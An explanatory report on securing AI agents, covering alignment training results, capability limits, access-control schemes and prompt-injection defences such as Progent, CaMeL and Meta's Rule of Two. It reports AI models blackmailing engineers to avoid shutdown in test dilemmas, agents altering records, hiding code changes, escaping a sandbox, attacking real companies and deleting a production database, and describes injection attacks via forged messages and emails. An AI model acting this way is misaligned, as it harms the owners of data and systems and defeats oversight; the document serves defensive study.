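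Fixed rules, unlike judgement, work only when somebody has anticipated the case. A model that followed the purpose of the rule against destructive git commands, and not just its wording, would have spared PocketOS's database. At DataTalks.Club, Claude's judgement was at one point better than Grigorev's, when it advised keeping the new site separate.

Training can also teach restraint, and sometimes this restraint carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why to behave well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

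The most efficient training material consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. It matched the best results from close imitations of the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on imitations of the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. A good score can therefore mean that developers have fixed little beyond the test case.

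Other results point in the same direction. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the values the models were meant to have. This changed what the models learned from identical training afterwards and substantially reduced misbehaviour in agent tests. Separately, Anthropic had Claude devise training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

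However, substantial evidence suggests that good behaviour learned in training often doesn't carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt to teach good behaviour through documents. The training worked on tests close to the documents, but on more realistic chat and agent tests, the model scored about the same whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned behaviour. These are early results for one model. Drawing more broadly on Anthropic's experience, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After the blackmail problem had largely gone, Anthropic searched other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

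The cybersecurity incidents are a harder test of the same question. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic had used their techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. Those models include Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which still attacked real companies in a situation that nobody had trained or tested them for. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could not rule out such cases.

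More training in accepting failure might have helped. Anthropic had built exercises that gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the resulting version much more usable. The company now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better). This supports the case for training, but it also shows that customers who trust a model's judgement are relying on the developer's training decisions. They had no part in this one and no practical way to detect its effects.

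OpenAI's researchers hope that agents will eventually need fewer restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that companies can trust with the same permissions as employees, but write, "We do not live in that future today". They wrote this in April 2026 and added in a footnote that this future might arrive as soon as late 2026. Even then, agents would still need outside safeguards, just as companies trust their accountants but require a second signature on large payments. Companies also have more reason to worry about a bad habit in an agent than in an employee, because thousands of agents that are copies of one model can all have the same habit at once.

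### What "main defence" means

The main defence is the one that has to hold when a failure would be unacceptable. When safeguards outside the model have that job, they should limit the damage from the model's worst possible choice to a loss the owner can survive. In its own products, Anthropic designs containment first and then works on the model's behaviour.

Outside safeguards can fail too. The cybersecurity incidents began when the environment failed, and Anthropic admits it had been relying largely on that single layer. It has since added others, including monitors that can stop a run. Once the models could reach the internet, their judgement was almost the only protection for the companies they found there. If Mythos 5 had behaved as the internal research model eventually did, its package might never have reached PyPI. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to behave well when other layers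 fail, which is a sensible goal even if a developer expects those layers to hold.

Developers also have to rely mostly on the agent's judgement within whatever limits the owner sets. An agent that is allowed to email customers can send a rude or mistaken message, and no permission rule will reliably catch it. Developers can accept that risk because the damage from one email is usually small. They can also let an agent experiment freely in a test copy that they can rebuild for $500. But a good test score is not enough reason to give the same agent a token that can delete a company's only copy of its data.

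## Limiting capability compared with guarding its use

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a very powerful AI into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by isolating it or deliberately keeping it less able. Motivation selection shapes its goals. The contrast between capability limits and guardrails grew out of this distinction but doesn't match it exactly. A check on an agent's commands doesn't change the agent's goals, so in Bostrom's scheme it belongs with capability control, even though the agent keeps its capabilities. People who deploy agents rarely get to choose a model's goals and mostly choose between removing a capability and checking its use.

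### One customer database, four levels of access

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer staff questions about its customer database, correct addresses, merge duplicate entries and delete the records of customers who ask to be removed. It could give the agent any of four levels of access.

| Access | Harm that remains | Work lost | What the designer must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An employee runs a faulty script that the agent wrote | Nearly all direct maintenance | Other routes to the database, such as a stray token |
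| Read-only | Leaked customer data, wrong reports, slow queries | Every correction, merge and deletion | Which records the agent can read and where it can send them |
| Write access with checks | Dangerous changes that the checks miss, and permitted changes that are wrong | Harmless changes that the checks block or delay | Every form a dangerous change can take |
| Full | Loss, corruption or leak of the whole database | None | How to recover from the worst case |

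An agent with read-only access to a database can still leak data if it can also send email. A customer could type instructions into the notes field of her own account, and the agent might email her everybody else's details. But the agent can't destroy the data, and Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production.

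Write access with checks requires the most from the designer. Commands that delete or empty a table are easy to block, but the designer also has to anticipate mistakes such as an update that omits the customer's number and so gives every customer the same address. Some errors look like normal changes, such as merging the records of two different people called Maria Silva.

A rough calculation shows when the checks are worth it. If the agent would make 10,000 changes a year, ten of them destructive, read-only access prevents all ten, along with the 9,990 useful ones. A check with a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent would let through one destructive change on average and block about 100 useful ones. If each useful change saves $2 of staff time, the check preserves about $19,800 of work a year, so it is better than read-only access only if the average destructive change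 costs less than that. If a destructive change costs $5 million, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.04 percent for the check to break even.

### Removing part of a power

The company can improve on all four options by splitting write access. Most useful changes affect one record and the worst accidents affect whole tables, so an account that can edit single records but not delete tables keeps most of the benefit at a much lower risk. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has a similar folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. An agent with this setting can still ruin a file by overwriting it.

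A designer can also withhold a capability most of the time. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding a risky tool from the agent until the task requires it and a trusted source has authorised it. The database agent would see its deletion tool only after the customer had confirmed the request, say by logging in to the company's website. Until then, the agent couldn't attempt a deletion for a guardrail to judge, provided that the surrounding software rejects calls to hidden tools.

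Their method also favours gentler tools. It gives each route to the goal a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. The operator sets λ according to how much extra work a safer route is worth. For example, the agent might remove a duplicate customer by deleting the entry in one step, which scores 1 + 4λ. Or it might find the entry, read it and mark it inactive, which scores 3 + λ. The second route has the lower, and therefore better, score whenever λ is above two thirds. At the default setting of 2, it scores 5 and the first route scores 9.

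In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, the method eliminated unauthorised access to high-risk tools, and agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. Tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. But the defence failed when injected text could forge the authorisation, and it doesn't stop an agent with permission to delete one customer from naming the wrong one. The designer no longer has to anticipate every dangerous command, but must still label each tool's risk correctly and decide which sources to trust.

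### More freedom inside a hard limit

Limiting an agent's capabilities makes it less useful, but can restore some of that usefulness by letting it work with less supervision. If the company can tolerate the worst possible outcome, it has little reason to check each step. For example, Anthropic offers an isolated environment for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action.

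The company in the example could give its agent full access to a copy of the database filled with invented customers, and no access to the live one. The agent could then delete tables, try several ways of merging duplicates and test the results without stopping for approval. An employee would carefully review the finished script once, instead of doing hundreds of hurried reviews, and then run it on the live database. The customers have to be invented because leaking a copy of real records does as much harm as leaking the originals.

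This arrangement depends on the separation being real, which it was not at SaaStr or PocketOS.

People also undo limits that get in their way. An employee who has to type in 300 corrections found by a read-only agent will be tempted to give it a password with write access. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev went without a separate setup to save a few dollars a month. Guardrails have the same weakness, since users switch off approval prompts, but limits create more work, so people have a stronger reason to remove them. A designer who removes a capability should offer a tolerable way to get the work done without it.

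### Why a weaker model is not automatically safer

The company could also leave the agent's access unchanged and use a less capable model. This helps only against harm that takes skill. Any model that can maintain the database can also destroy it, because deleting a customer table takes one short command.

A weaker model may be more likely to cause damage by accident, because it will probably misread more situations. If a weak model makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 tasks and a strong one once in 10,000, switching to the weak model multiplies the expected loss by ten.

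Limiting capability can be the better option when a good barrier prevents the agent from doing damage. To get past a read-only account, an agent might need to find an unknown flaw in the database software, and a weak model will probably fail even if it tries. A weaker model therefore makes most sense when the main worry is a skilled attack, and least when the agent already has the access it needs to do damage.

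### Models held back from release

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, which raised concerns about skilled attacks. Instead, it gave a small number of partners access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Simon Willison, a software developer, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time to prepare. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

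That took less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had replaced a limit with a guardrail, since the public model still has the dangerous skills and filters control when customers can use them.

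Anthropic soon had to suspend access to both models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force this on 12 June, and that the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement for the next versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

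Holding back Mythos Preview gave defenders time, though nobody can measure how many attacks this prevented. But withholding a model from customers doesn't protect anyone from the developer's own use of it, because the model can do damage as soon as somebody gives it tools. Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model both broke into real systems during Anthropic's security tests.

Developers can also slow down the work that produces stronger models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian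 states might then build powerful AI first.

A six-week delay is long for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind, but some critics want a far longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They want an international agreement because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. The six-week delay is easier to defend on Amodei's narrower grounds, since it is enough time to fix some security problems.

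### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

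Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause hurt it competitively. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

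Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for this measure. It argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict, and that the varied techniques added later mainly put that intelligence to use.

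Perplexity has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He objected to basing a limit on loss because loss does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

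The best evidence in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) comes from OpenAI's models. The paper gives the figures below. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
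| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can likely do, but not the most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He adds that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently.

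*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises Kaplan's other objections, which concern how companies would respond. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model, with almost no drawback for itself. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

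A cap might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would hold, and companies under a cap would probably work harder on whatever it didn't limit.

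Kaplan argues convincingly against using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements, where it is more useful. A model with a very low loss is almost certain to be capable, and its developer can learn this before reinforcement learning turns it into a skilled agent. Kaplan prefers to track a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures would catch o3, but some of them can be made only once a dangerous model exists. The results can also be too low if testers don't elicit everything a model can do.

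Both proposals therefore need detection, which a limit on access avoids. A database can enforce a read-only account without any measure of the agent's capability, whereas a limit on capability depends on a measurement that can let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one. Neither proposal would help much with the customer database. Claude Opus 4.6, which deleted PocketOS's data with a single request, was less capable than the model Anthropic withheld that month, and a cap on future models would leave Opus 4.6 in use.

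## Access control: what the agent is permitted to do

Access control determines which operations a program may perform on which resources. A read-only database account is one example. The basic principles come from computer security and are half a century old, and most methods for controlling agents adapt them.

### Three principles from 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles, three of which matter most for agents.

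Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage a mistake or an attack can do. For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries doesn't need permission to issue refunds.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every protected operation, every time. With agents, it can be hard to find a point where software can monitor every operation and also identify what it does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks would be useless, because the same click can buy a plane ticket or close a window. A system called ceLLMate therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, where a purchase is recognisable whatever the agent clicked.

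A system with fail-safe defaults denies any operation that nobody has explicitly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this approach because designers make mistakes. If a designer forgets to allow something useful, a user complains and the designer fixes it, but an operation missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands had this kind of gap.

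### Authority, permission, grant and approval

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* separates four of the meanings of "allowed": authority, permission, grant and approval. Authority is everything someone may access or change. In an online shop that uses a support agent to issue refunds, a finance manager's authority might cover every payment the shop makes. A permission is a single rule, such as one that allows a refund on order 123. A grant gives the agent part of a person's authority under stated conditions, such as refunds of up to $50 until the conversation ends. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an extension to the grant.

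A program that doesn't track whose authority it is using can be tricked into using its own authority for someone else. In 1988, Norm Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. His example was a compiler with permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user without access to the directory told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records using the permission it had been given for statistics.

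Iyer and Babu call AI agents confused deputies "by construction", because they act on natural-language instructions that may come from an attacker. To prevent this, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *AIRGuard* that data may inform the agent's reasoning but cannot authorise an action. For example, a document written by an attacker might describe an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint. The agent can learn from the document that the address exists, but the description does not authorise it to send company reports there. Similarly, a customer's message saying "your manager has already approved this" does not count as approval.

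### Identities and credentials

An agent needs its own identity. If it logs in as the finance manager, the payment service can't distinguish its requests from hers, so the service can't give the agent a lower limit than hers or block the agent without blocking her. The identity should also record whom the agent is acting for. Several proposals in the survey do this by using existing login protocols to link the user, the agent and the permitted scope.

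The credential for this identity should have narrow permissions, expire soon and be inaccessible to the agent. The PocketOS token had broad permissions, and the agent could access it. It is safer to keep the credential with an intermediary, a separate program that checks the agent's request against the grant and contacts the payment service on the agent's behalf. An agent that searches for tokens will then not find this one. In a design called SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the intermediary carries out only an operation that matches it.

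Agents also pass work to other agents, and each should receive no more permission than its part of the job needs. Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, allow this without a new request to the service that issued the token. The payment service starts with a secret key k and a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each restriction produces a new signature:

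s₀ = H(k, token number)

s₁ = H(s₀, "refunds only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "order 123 only")

s₃ = H(s₂, "expires at 15:10")

The main agent gives its helper the token number, the three restrictions and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. The payment service has k, so it can repeat the calculation. It accepts the token only if its result matches s₃ and the request satisfies every restriction. The helper can add a fourth restriction by applying H to s₃. It would need s₂ to remove the expiry time, and it can't work out s₂ from s₃.

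This guarantees that passing a token on never adds permissions, but not that the original scope was right. Some systems let a model choose that scope. Restrictions can also be lost when one component translates them for another. In the survey's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but doesn't restrict the content or recipient. The mail service would check this credential correctly and still let the agent send the summary to Bob. To keep the agent within what the user approved, each restriction must be included in the credential or enforced by a later check.

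### Hiding tools the agent does not need

The harness can leave a tool out of the list it sends to the model, as Uppala's proxy did in *Prompts Don't Protect* and as Iyer and Babu propose for risky tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that does this. Its main agent hands jobs to sub-agents, and each sub-agent gets only the tools on its own list. If a developer doesn't supply a list, the sub-agent gets a fixed set of safe tools, which is a fail-safe default. In plan mode, OpenDev offers only tools that read.

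*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a simple version of tool hiding on AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. At the start of each task, a model picked the tools the task needed, and the harness removed the rest. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20.

Hiding a dangerous tool from the agent can't help when the task requires that tool. To stop an agent with a payment tool from paying the wrong person, a safeguard has to check the arguments, which are the inputs the model fills in for each call.

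### A refund policy, worked through

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules, without using a language model. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A forbidding rule also specifies whether Progent stops the agent, asks a person to decide, or returns an error message so that the agent can try another way.

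Suppose a customer has logged in to the shop's website to complain about order 123, which cost $240. The shop lets its agent refund up to $50 per order without asking anyone. In simplified notation, the policy for this conversation could be:

```
allow   read_order     if order = 123
allow   issue_refund   if order = 123 and amount > 0 and total ≤ $50
ask     issue_refund   if order = 123 and amount > 0 and $50 < total ≤ $240
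block   everything else
```

The total is the new refund plus everything the shop has already refunded on the order. Without it, an agent with a $50 limit per refund could refund the whole order in five payments of $48. In Progent's notation, the third line would be a forbidding rule that refers the call to a person. Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so separate software would have to track the total.

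Three calls show how the policy works:

1. The customer reports a broken mug, and the agent calls `issue_refund` for $30 on order 123. The total would be $30, so the second rule allows the call and the payment service pays.
2. The customer pastes in a message, supposedly from the shop's billing team, that asks for another $30 on order 456. The model believes it and makes the call. No rule mentions order 456, so the checker blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent can continue with order 123.
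3. The customer finds a broken plate worth $40. That is below the limit, but the total would be $70. The third rule holds the call and asks a supervisor. If she agrees, the refund goes through.

The checker handles all three calls correctly, even though the second one fooled the model. But the shop has to take the order number from the customer's login. If the policy used a number from the conversation, the customer could choose anybody's order.

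A shop also can't assume, as Shi and colleagues do for Progent, that the user is honest and that attacks arrive in the data the agent reads. Some of the shop's users will try to get money they aren't owed, so its staff need to write the main limits themselves. Progent supports this with fixed rules that it applies before any rules for the current task, and no later rule can allow a call that a fixed rule forbids.

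### Following the data

A refund can have the right order number and a permitted amount, and still go to a bank account that the agent copied from an attacker's message. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each value as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or not secret, and tracking where it goes. When a program combines two values, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so joining trusted text to untrusted text produces untrusted text. The refund tool can then reject an untrusted account number, and the email tool can block secret data from being sent outside the company.

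Blocking sensitive calls after untrusted input is very restrictive in an ordinary agent, because everything the model reads goes into the same prompt. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the checks block sensitive calls for the rest of the task. In tests by Costa and colleagues on an agent running GPT-4o, the checks reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero, but the agent completed far fewer tasks when nobody was attacking it.

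| Type of task | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to recover some of this loss. FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, a second model with no tools reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable. The main model passes that variable to the messaging tool without reading it. An instruction hidden in an email could spoil the summary but not change the recipient.

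When a task depends on what the emails say, such as whether one of them asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, which leaves it little room to pass on a planted command. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks on average than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering.

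Even a one-word answer can do a lot of harm, depending on the question it settles. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example "is this draft approved for external release?" A yes from a source with no right to approve the release could result in a confidential document leaving the company.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Suppose an employee asks the agent to refund the broken item that a customer describes in an email. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

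1. A privileged model reads the employee's request but not the email, and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value comes from.
3. When the program needs to know which item broke, a second model with no tools reads the email and returns the item's name.
4. The program looks up the price in the shop's records and calls the refund tool. Before the call runs, the interpreter checks each argument and its origin against the policy.

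An instruction in the email can't add a payment to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The customer could still trick the second model into naming a more expensive item, so the refund tool may need a rule against amounts that depend on untrusted text. But that rule would also block legitimate refunds, since the email always determines which item the shop refunds.

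In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured this trade-off by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policy checks, the two versions completed 67 and 71 percent of the tasks, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but both versions completed only 37.5 percent of the tasks. Separating the two models had stopped nearly all the attacks without the checks, which stopped the remaining few but reduced the share of tasks completed by almost half.

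The exact loss is uncertain because there were only 16 banking tasks, each repeated three times. The checks might also be worth more against harder attacks, because in two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that the task's program would never contain. However, a similar system called TypeGuard lost about as much on the Slack tasks, completing 8 of 21 instead of 15.

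Garby and colleagues built a rival agent that completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 with its checks on. Its program can declare in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data may be used for a protected action, such as letting a certain bill determine who gets paid. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this kind of attack, because the user asked the agent to obey the file.

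Data tracking is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable, `rich`, to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. A later line can then email an outsider if `rich` is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues' own system has computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak.

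### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will label all their data, so in October 2025 Meta published a simpler guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two". It lists three properties that an agent can have during one session:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties. If a task requires all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

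The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, sees their orders and pays out money. The shop could split the work between two agents. The first would read the complaint and choose a reason from a fixed list, and the second would issue the refund after seeing only that reason and the order record. The second agent would not read anything the customer wrote, although the customer would still influence its decision through the reason.

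The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, and it identifies the most dangerous combination. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do serious harm. One that reads public comments and can edit the company's website could deface it without seeing any private data. The rule also addresses only prompt injection. An agent that works only on its owner's files and has access to production satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by mistake, as the agent at PocketOS did.

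### When nobody knows the plan in advance

All these mechanisms need somebody to decide what the agent may do, and the main objection is that nobody can know this in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and reviewers can compare the list with the code. An agent starts with a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, it has no fixed code and no developer who can list its permissions.

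In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything on the site. A policy fixed in advance would have to be broad enough to cover both requests and everything else the user might want.

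One answer is to derive the policy from the task. In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes the rules before the agent has seen any outside data. It can propose new rules as the agent learns more, and ordinary software determines whether a proposal would give the agent more freedom. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

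A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do the jobs listed in a certain email. At first, the policy lets the agent search only for that email. The jobs are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model that writes the rules proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, an expansion that needs approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction fools the model that writes the rules, adding the email-sending tool would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

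On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without a marked loss of completed tasks. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. Only 6 percent of the policy updates were expansions, so asking a person about each expansion would be practical. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

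The headline figures come from tests in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee prevents nothing there, so the 1.0 percent reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Progent probably lost less usefulness than CaMeL because it enforces less. It doesn't track where a call's arguments came from, and an attack that stays within the permitted calls will succeed, so Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel.

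Qin and colleagues take a similar approach in AIRGuard. Each step of a task inherits authority from the task as a whole, and this authority expires and can become narrower but never broader. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of a sensitive action. It can use this estimate to make a stricter decision, but not to permit an action that the task doesn't cover.

The most useful experiment in the AIRGuard paper compared putting the policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt with enforcing it. The attack success rate was 22 percent without a defence, 17 percent with the policy in the prompt, and 4 percent with enforcement. Enforcement also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 86 to 75 percent, while the prompt left it unchanged. In a separate test with two GPT models, 17 attacks got past AIRGuard, 11 of them because it did not classify the decisive step as risky.

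Another answer is to tie permissions to a plan. The agent proposes how it will do the task, and the system grants only what that plan requires. A program called MiniScope selects permissions in this way. But an intrusive plan can need every permission it asks for, so *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. If G is the set of permissions the agent already has, and A(π) is the set that plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

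A(π) ⊆ G.

To write a report, for example, an agent could process a few approved records on the company's own computers, or collect a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the first plan is better because it discloses less data. The agent should ask for more access only if it finds no adequate plan within its existing permissions. Because the agent may need to explore before it can plan, the survey suggests first granting limited access for exploration, then deciding what further access to grant.

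These methods answer most of the objection. Permissions don't have to be complete at the start, as long as the agent can't extend them itself. The methods work less well when the instructions are in the data, as with the email full of jobs, because someone then has to judge whether each expansion of the permissions is legitimate.

### Weak points that remain

The software will enforce a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. If the refund policy didn't require a positive amount, a refund of minus $40 would pass, and some payment systems might treat it as a charge. If the payment service counts in cents and the rule in dollars, the limit will be wrong by a factor of 100. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for this weakness, since its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Progent includes tools that detect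 type errors and overlapping conditions, but they can't check whether the rules match what the shop intended. The same paper warns that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step should prevent this, provided the approver notices that the update loosens them.

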